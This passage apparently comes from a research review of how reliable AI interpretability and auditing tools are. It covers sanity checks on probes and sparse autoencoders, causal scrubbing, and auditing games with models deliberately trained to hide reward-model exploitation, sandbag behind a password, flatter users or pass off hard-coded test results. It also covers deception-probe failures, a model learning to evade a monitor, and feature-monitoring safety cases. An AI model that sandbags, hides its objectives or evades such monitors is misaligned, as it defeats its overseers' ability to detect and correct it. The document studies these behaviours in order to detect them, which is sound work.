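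*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this check into a statistical test. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and score the result, for example by a probe's accuracy. They then give the network random weights and repeat the whole procedure B times. If k of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network. If 30 of them do, p is about 0.31, and the method has probably not found anything the network learned.

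The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an early language model. Probes that separated positive from negative film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. Probes on a random network can do well because the network still transforms each word consistently, so a review that contains "terrible" remains easy to classify.

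A third experiment tested whether the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from a small language model's representations of their names. The representations of individual words, before any layer processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After passing through random layers, they accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. This suggests the model learned something about geography in those layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would imply.

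A probe that fails this test may still be useful, for example for flagging conversations about a certain topic. The failure matters when somebody uses the probe as evidence of what the model is doing. If a probe for deception works equally well on a random network, it has probably learned which words often appear with deception in its training examples.

Tests of sparse autoencoders can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model label each feature, then use the label to judge which words activated it. In the largest model, labels for the random copies did about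 as well as labels for the real one. When the researchers replaced every word with fresh noise, the labels did little better than chance, so the test can detect when there is no structure to find. The random copies probably preserve structure that was already in the text.

In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random copies they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The usual scores don't reflect this difference. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* describes a variant that is designed to make the computation between features sparse as well, so that each feature depends on only a few others. This works better on trained models than on random ones, so the variant does detect an effect of training.

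In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the tool instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed some of the autoencoders' components at or near random values. If the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned the model's concepts, these autoencoders should have scored badly.

| Score (higher is better) | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
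|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these measures are clearly not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. This does not mean that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, since even the partly random versions learned a good deal. In one of them, each feature's direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, which leaves room for a substantial learned component.

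### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can test a method more directly if they know the right answer. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 features at a time from a set of 3,200 that they had chosen. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder on these activations and counted how many of the original features each one found.

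When all 3,200 features were equally common, one design, TopK, found 99.9% of them. Another found only 3, even though it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data. The team then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four designs now accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features the designs found were among the most common.

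Reading through an autoencoder's dictionary can miss dangerous features that the model rarely uses. A language model uses features for punctuation constantly, but it might use a feature for deceiving an auditor very rarely. An autoencoder can reconstruct the model's activations quite well without learning the rarely used feature.

A tool can also find mechanisms that do not exist. An experiment on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used a model that only computes absolute values, turning −3 into 3, for example. The researchers trained a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what part of a model computes. One point occurred repeatedly in the training data, and the transcoder memorised it by learning a special feature that recognised the point and produced the right output. The model itself treats that point like any other. Comparing only outputs would not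 have revealed this difference, because the transcoder's outputs were correct.

### Practical tasks and predictions

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a large language model to check other explanations against, so some test whether an explanation is useful instead. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect users who want a model's assistance with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and used nearly as many for a harder final test, which included jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

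The researchers expected autoencoders to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, since a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. But ordinary linear probes, which use all the activations, were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features handled familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

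The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost some relevant information. The autoencoders did quickly reveal accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and the team cleaned up the data. Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept using them for exploratory work.

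A method can beat a linear probe at classification without giving a true explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations by whether they help to predict behaviour. Their method starts from an odd behaviour in a model. For example, Gemma 3, a Google model, misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. An AI investigator made different edits to the prompt and collected 30 new responses to each version. Renaming the code's "max" and "min" parameters to "a" and "b" cut the mistakes from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names more than the arithmetic.

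After collecting many such cases, the researchers asked another AI model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. This predictor saw the original conversation, and in some runs it could also consult a tool that reads activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders and two kinds of model trained to answer questions about activations or describe them in words. None of them improved the predictions for either of the two models studied. Changing the predictor to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference, nor did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings.

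The tools sometimes helped. One reported that Gemma was probably generating a number between the minimum and the maximum, which was a good clue to the coding mistake. In other cases they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. They usually mentioned the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see, but hardly ever the connection between them. The tool that describes activations in words stated a connection of the form "X causes Y" for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

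All three tools had helped in earlier experiments on models with deliberately implanted flaws, so the result may depend on the type of behaviour. Most of the cases here were fairly simple, and more elaborate misbehaviour may leave clearer traces in the activations. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been too close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools can provide evidence that nothing else does, but that people should treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

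### How much of a behaviour an explanation recovers

An explanation may be true and still leave out most of what a network does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to measure this. An explanation implies that some activations don't matter for a behaviour, or matter only through certain information they carry. Researchers replace those activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If the explanation is complete, the network will perform as well as before.

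*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a detailed test on a two-layer language model. If a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley". This ability is called induction. In the standard account, a component in the first layer marks each piece of text with the piece before it. An "induction head" in the second layer then looks for a place marked "urs" and copies what it finds there.

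The intact model had a loss, or prediction error, of 0.160 on suitable texts. When the induction heads received unrelated text instead, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation that leaves the model with loss L therefore recovers

(0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

of what the induction heads contribute. The standard account recovered 35%. Its parts did better separately. The claim about what the heads copy recovered 90%, the claim about how they recognise the right place recovered 79%, and the claim about what they search for recovered 51%.

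The researchers then raised the figure to 62% by allowing for the average effect of other first-layer components, and to 76% by also allowing for the last three pieces of text instead of one. Leaving several first-layer components completely intact raised it to 91%, but the explanation then covered much less of what those components do. A more specific version recovered 86%. Researchers can always raise the figure by making an explanation less specific, and it reaches 100% when they leave the whole network untouched, which explains nothing about how the network works.

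Online discussions of causal scrubbing have sometimes put the share recovered at 20% to 50%. The standard account's 35% falls in this range, but the refined versions did much better. The percentages are also hard to interpret. In another small network, which checks whether parentheses balance, a detailed explanation recovered 72% of the loss by a similar measure. Yet when the network was restricted to what the explanation allowed, its predictions were worse than giving the same probability every time. The score was this high because its zero point was a network that was confidently wrong on a large share of inputs.

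Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no source for this range. An explanation that recovers 60% may be good enough for some purposes if the rest consists of small inaccuracies in ordinary cases. But components outside a circuit may also handle unusual cases, which matters for alignment because a dangerous behaviour may well be one of them.

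The maze agent might head for the exit in all but one of every 10,000 mazes, and attack the door locks in that one because of a certain pattern of tiles. An explanation that mentions only the exit would predict its behaviour correctly in 99.99% of mazes. An inspector who saw that figure would have good reason to trust the explanation, but would not know that the agent sometimes attacks locks.

### Reducing noise in the Jacobian lens

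Some errors come from the tool used to read a network. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which the company introduced in 2026, translates activations in the middle of a language model into words. It is meant to show which concepts the model is working with before it has written anything. Researchers first calculate how a small change to an activation would change the activations in the model's last layer. A table of such sensitivities is called a Jacobian. They average the tables over many prompts and positions in the text to get one table J for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and apply the model's own final step U, which turns activations into scores for words:

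word scores = U × rescale(J × h)

A few extreme positions can distort the average. If 95 positions have a sensitivity of 1 and five have a sensitivity of 40, the average is 2.95, and the five account for more than two thirds of it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. Their revised version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters and calculates a separate table for each. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason.

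Ayonrinde and Lindsey present their work as preliminary. In their tests, the revised lens more reliably found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, such as "France" when a question asks for the capital of the country where the Louvre is. Such tests are useful because the researchers know roughly what the model has to work out. But if they tune a lens to show the steps they expect, it might filter out an unexpected step, which is what an auditor would most like to see.

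Researchers can also use the original lens to change a model's behaviour by pushing the model's activations towards or away from a word. This is some evidence that the lens's readings relate to how the model works. But the lens has limits that better averaging won't remove. Barez and colleagues point out that it reads single tokens, so "photo" might be part of "photoperiodism" or of something else. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens was most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. Readings from earlier layers were noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeated what the model was about to write.

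### Five criteria for current tools

Barez and colleagues propose judging every method by the same five criteria. They do not grade existing tools, but the experiments give a fair idea of how the tools would score.

| Criterion | What it asks | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of changing the components? | Mixed. Some saliency maps hardly depend on the network, and fast methods for finding circuits only approximate the effects. |
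| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Good only for small networks and narrow behaviours. Autoencoders can miss most rare features. |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, other settings or a paraphrase? | Weak. Autoencoder features and circuits can both change with such choices. |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Best for circuits on narrow tasks, though Geng and colleagues found that a standard score often picks the worse circuit. |
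| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Feature labels read well, even for random networks. Three tools gave AI predictors no help, and studies with people are expensive. |

None of the tools clearly meets all five. Linear probes did best on a practical task, but they are used to show only that some information is present in the activations. A circuit is a much stronger claim about how a network works, and the evidence for circuits comes mostly from narrow tasks. The methods are also hard to compare because researchers tend to test them on different problems. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets up a shared benchmark with four tasks and five models.

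These failures matter more when an auditor wants to show that a fault is absent than when the auditor is looking for faults. Showing that a fault is absent requires an explanation that is complete even on rare inputs, and explanations have done worst on tests of completeness.

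## Experiments with models made misaligned on purpose

When an auditor runs a tool on an ordinary model and finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed something. Researchers can tell which if they plant a flaw themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, usually train it not to admit this, and have people or AI agents who don't know the flaw audit it. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can count how often each tool helps the auditors find it. They call this an auditing game, and they call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

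### The first large auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the first large game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target model exploited flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, if a reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, a chatbot can raise its score by adding chocolate to every recipe, whether or not the user wants it.

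*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted this objective in two stages. They first trained the model on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were as harmless as the chocolate one, but another was a bias against advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 biases and to conceal why.

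*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective and three of them found it, so an audit can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But in the early work on this model, access to the training data was crucial to success, and the internal tools helped mainly by leading auditors to the right part of that data.

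In a follow-up experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

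Ordinary search can also work very well. In their own version of the game, agents that could search only the first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later-stage data, where they expected to find the cause.

An outside auditor may not have access to the training data. Even a developer who has all of it may find no document that describes the problem, because a flaw that nobody planted need not come from any particular text.

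### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that might help such an auditor, the natural language autoencoder. It describes activations in ordinary English, and it consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target. The first, called the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If its attempt is ĥ, the error is

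error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. Training reduces the average error over a large number of activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The target itself doesn't change.

Researchers measure the result as

variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

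A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude's summaries of ordinary texts. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the words.

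One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then often ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

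For auditing, the more important test was the game with the reward-model objective. An AI agent investigated the target and won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited the biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The new tool helped a lot, but agents using it still failed at least 85% of the time.

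The autoencoders also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the first-stage data, where a simple search worked well. They mostly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

Even 12% to 15% may be optimistic for a real audit. The agents knew that the model was misaligned and that its behaviours had a common cause. The researchers also trained the autoencoder on the layer where earlier work had located the model's representation of reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often revealed individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose.

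The descriptions also contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean history, one autoencoder generated a description that mentioned a particular chronicle, which does not appear in the text. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training even as the reconstructions improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes false claims whose wording affects the reconstruction.

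An auditor can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but usually needs claims about what the model was considering, which are much harder to check. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also infer things that the activation does not contain. A probe has much less capacity to do this. Anthropic's researchers therefore use the descriptions to form hypotheses and look for other evidence before trusting them, as they did when the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised tests without saying so. Cost also makes it impractical to describe every token beyond about ten thousand tokens.

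Other researchers have tried the method on a simpler kind of secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Autoencoders trained on the original models, which had not yet learned the secret, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Copying the models' answers would not have revealed the word, although a good guess from the hints might have. This partly addresses a common objection to such tools, that they may simply reproduce the text the model is processing.

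### Comparing tools on 56 models

A tool may work on one target for reasons that don't apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and passing off hard-coded test results as a solution to an impossible programming problem. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a more effective method or a less effective one.

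An AI agent could chat with each target and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools were all black-box. The most successful, at 58.0%, drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text from many different openings that a helper model supplies. A similar tool, at 53.2%, has the target write the user's side of a conversation. The third, at 51.6%, starts the target's answer for it. Without the helper model, these tools were no better than chat.

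Text completion did especially well, at 86.6%, on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents and had the weaker training against confession. This may be because a model trained on documents about its own flaw reproduces similar text when it continues a passage. The advantage was modest on models trained with example conversations and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession.

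White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest targets. On models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. With one tool, which pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty, the agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time. Models altered this way often confessed to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

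Results varied widely between behaviours. For one model biased against AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8, and a tool that answers questions about activations in 14. Two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 runs each. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. Getting the model to write the user's side worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

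The agent caused some of the failures. In the model that hard-coded test results, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might use the same evidence better.

Another option is to train the target to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of these copies report its own behaviour. On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, Sheshadri and colleagues measured 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's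 advantage over the best black-box tool may be only about one percentage point. Using an adapter requires access to the target's weights, but it doesn't show the auditor how the target computes its answers.

Shenoy and colleagues also applied an adapter to a copy of the model with the reward-model objective. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, up from 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 was a bias that nobody had directly trained the model to act on. But the answers never mentioned the aim of pleasing reward models, which auditors of the original had to find.

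Black-box methods may work well partly because current models write out so much of their reasoning. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested this with clinical models that had planted biases about race, gender and age. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, the more often black-box audits found it, with a correlation of 0.79.

### Telling flawed models from sound ones

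Every AuditBench model has a planted flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. The UK AI Security Institute included sound models in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging.

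The red team prepared for the detection methods it considered likely. It trained a strong model, Cedar, to imitate a much weaker one unless a password was present, so that Cedar's mistakes looked genuine. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. Of the three benign models, one overused double negatives, one sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and one was a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

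The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to detect deception. In a second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
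| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a padded small model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because the rules for winning required it to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of being one. But it also wrote after the first phase that only Cedar should be deployed.

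White-box evidence was better than black-box evidence in that phase. Transcripts showed nothing suspicious about Cedar, and changing the prompt improved some sound models' scores more than Cedar's. Probes gave clearly raised scores on many tests only for Cedar, but the team did not trust the probes enough to act on this. There was some reason for doubt, since the probes also responded to double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and failed completely on Oak.

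Training on a single correct answer was the most useful method. It restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. The same training raised a sound model's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Developers who only want to know what a model can do may not need that proof, since they can train the model this way and measure it again.

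The rules barred the red team from training its models against white-box detectors, because earlier work had shown that models trained this way can evade them.

Shenoy and colleagues later tried an adapter on Cedar and Oak. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these two models, compared with 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging. The difference is real, but using it to detect sandbagging would require many answers and a good comparison group.

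### Probes on new kinds of lie

Probes for deception do very well on lies like those in their training examples, but an auditor seldom knows in advance how a model will lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on labelled examples that included outright fabrications and tested them on four other kinds of lie.

They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table has their results for a standard linear probe on two layers of a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral.

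| Kind of lie | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Misdescribes itself, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denies having dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The probe averaged 0.47 across all four, slightly worse than guessing. More elaborate probes did no better overall, and in a second model, features from a sparse autoencoder gave about the same results as the raw activations. Probes trained on examples of the same kind of lie averaged 0.93, so the activations do contain the information, but a probe trained on one kind of lie doesn't reliably detect another. On the last kind, the probe was wrong so consistently that reversing its outputs would have made it quite good, but an auditor would have to know which kind of lie to expect before doing that.

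Moustafa and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates, but their figures imply a minimum. A lie that the probe flags always has a higher score than an honest answer that it doesn't flag. If the probe flags a share r of the lies and a share f of the honest answers, such pairs make up r × (1 − f) of all pairs, so

AUROC ≥ r × (1 − f)

For wrong answers to dangerous questions, the probe on the later layer flagged 76% of the lies with an AUROC of 0.31. These figures imply that it also flagged at least 59% of the honest answers, because the share it left unflagged can be at most 0.31/0.76, or about 41%. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but would also miss more lies.

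*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 2,000 probes. The best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after testing raised it by 0.108. This is more encouraging for a developer concerned about a specific threat than for one who wants to rule out deception in general.

### What a clean audit is worth

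Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 models are misaligned, and an audit flags 80% of the misaligned models and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Sound | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The audit clears 800 models, 40 of which are misaligned. A clean result therefore reduces the probability that a model is misaligned from 20% to 5%. That is useful evidence, but a developer who released all 800 models would release 40 misaligned ones.

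A second audit of the 800 would clear 8 of the 40 misaligned models and 722 of the 760 sound ones, so about 1.1% of the cleared models would be misaligned. This assumes that the second audit's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the 40 models passed because the tools cannot detect their kind of flaw, repeating the audit will not help much.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the audit flags only 20% of misaligned models and 5% of sound ones, it clears 920 of 1,000 models, and 160 of those are misaligned. A clean audit is then very weak evidence of alignment, since it lowers the probability that a model is misaligned only from 20% to about 17%.

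Nobody knows how often audits detect flaws that no one planted. To measure this, researchers would need a collection of models whose natural flaws they had identified in some other way, including flaws that audits miss. They can't count the flaws that everyone has overlooked. They would also need models they knew to be sound, to measure false alarms, and some idea of how common misalignment is.

Success rates from auditing games can't simply replace these numbers. The AuditBench agents knew there was something to find and had ten guesses at what it was. Even so, their success rate, averaged across tools, ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those from an easier trial game, and a single blue team were too few to estimate detection rates.

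### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them with a short, narrow round of training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's representations. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely. Some models are also trained on invented documents that describe their flaw in plain English, and a tool that turns activations into words may be able to recover that description.

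Models made misaligned on purpose may also be harder to detect than models that become misaligned on their own. A red team can train a model directly to sandbag, so it can underperform without any sign of this in its written reasoning. A present-day model that decided on its own to sandbag might well write down its plan. In an easier trial game, before the red team had seriously tried to deceive anyone, the blue team used transcripts to identify one of two sandbagging models and did not wrongly flag any others.

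Models trained to have a flaw sometimes barely show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models before using them. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the planted behaviour is too weak rather than that the tool failed.

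A deeper objection is that planted deception may differ in kind from the deception people worry about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers when it sees a certain phrase may have a reflex and no intention to deceive. A detector could therefore work perfectly on such reflexes and miss planned deception, or the reverse.

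Role-play causes a similar problem. In one test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as the scenario required, but it also described the agent's ramrod posture and the adrenaline in his veins, as a novelist would. It is unclear whether a good detector should flag this response. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda conclude that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. They add that training flaws into a model on purpose doesn't solve this, because researchers would still have to establish what the trained model believes and wants.

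Despite these arguments, tools may still work on natural flaws, and a detector trained on simple lies might work on complicated ones. But the only direct comparison so far is discouraging. The three tools that failed to improve predictions in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues had all helped in auditing games.

Researchers can also study flaws that a model picks up because its training rewards them. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned more reward for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. This experiment is closer to how a real flaw might arise, but because nobody planted the strategy, it is not known whether the model planned to fool the monitor or had only picked up a habit of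 criticising some applicants.

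## Interpretability in release decisions and incident investigations

Nobody knows how often audits catch flaws that no one planted, but developers still have to decide whether to release their models. They can justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In 2024 Roger Grosse sketched a safety case that would rest mainly on interpretability. Anthropic's full argument about a real model, written a year later, relied mostly on other evidence.

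### A safety case built on features

Grosse's sketch is one of the *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that might cause a catastrophe, because people misuse them or because they act on their own. Developers can defend the release of a weaker model by showing that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Grosse asked what they could argue once they could no longer show this. He labelled all three sketches hypothetical and warned that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

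Developers following the plan would first break the model's activations into features, using a sparse autoencoder or a similar method, and pick out "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. To find these, they would read automatically generated labels and check which features become active when they instruct the model to behave badly or alter its activations to make it do so. They would then have to show that these features would activate if the model planned to cause harm. One way to test this is a game in which a red team trains a model to misbehave in one situation and tries to get it past the checks.

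After release, the developers would monitor the features during all use of the model, inside and outside the company. If the features activated more than a handful of times, the developers would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one.

If every step worked, the developers could claim that the model is not plotting a catastrophe. This claim, that a named fault is absent, is third on the four-step scale and much stronger than any claim the auditing games have supported.

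Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find such features. Under the plan's rule, a feature of high concern almost never activates in ordinary use, and a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that are active on some of its training inputs. Developers would therefore have to activate the feature artificially. They could look for it in an earlier version of the model that had not yet had safety training, run the model on transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write, or push the model's activations in a harmful direction. Telling the model to behave badly is probably not enough, since developers would not want a model that takes catastrophic actions on request.

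All these methods assume that a feature found in artificial conditions will also activate in the real case. Goldowsky-Dill thought that developers might gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but doubted they could gather enough to be very confident. He was more hopeful about features that are worrying only in some contexts. For example, a model may lie harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman, and a deception feature found in such role-play might also activate when the model vouches for code that contains a hidden backdoor.

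One of the people behind the sketch agreed that finding features of high concern was an open problem. Developers might need a rule that combines features, such as raising an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and no feature indicates that the model is attributing the thought to a fictional character. Korznikov and colleagues later found another difficulty, which is that autoencoders mostly recover common features and miss rare ones, even in artificial data where the true features are known.

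The withdrawal rule also requires the features to be extremely specific. A model that has a million conversations a day has 365 million a year, so to keep false alarms below five a year, the features must activate in fewer than one in 73 million harmless conversations. Because n tests without an activation support a rate below about 3/n, the developers would need to test about 219 million harmless conversations without a single activation. A large company could do that, but it could not collect nearly as many examples of real plotting. If the features activated in all of 50 models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, they might still miss up to 6% of such models, and the result would be weak evidence about models that became misaligned in some other way.

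### The sabotage risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4, a model that people were already using. They concluded that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that the model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for a future obligation under Anthropic's safety policy.

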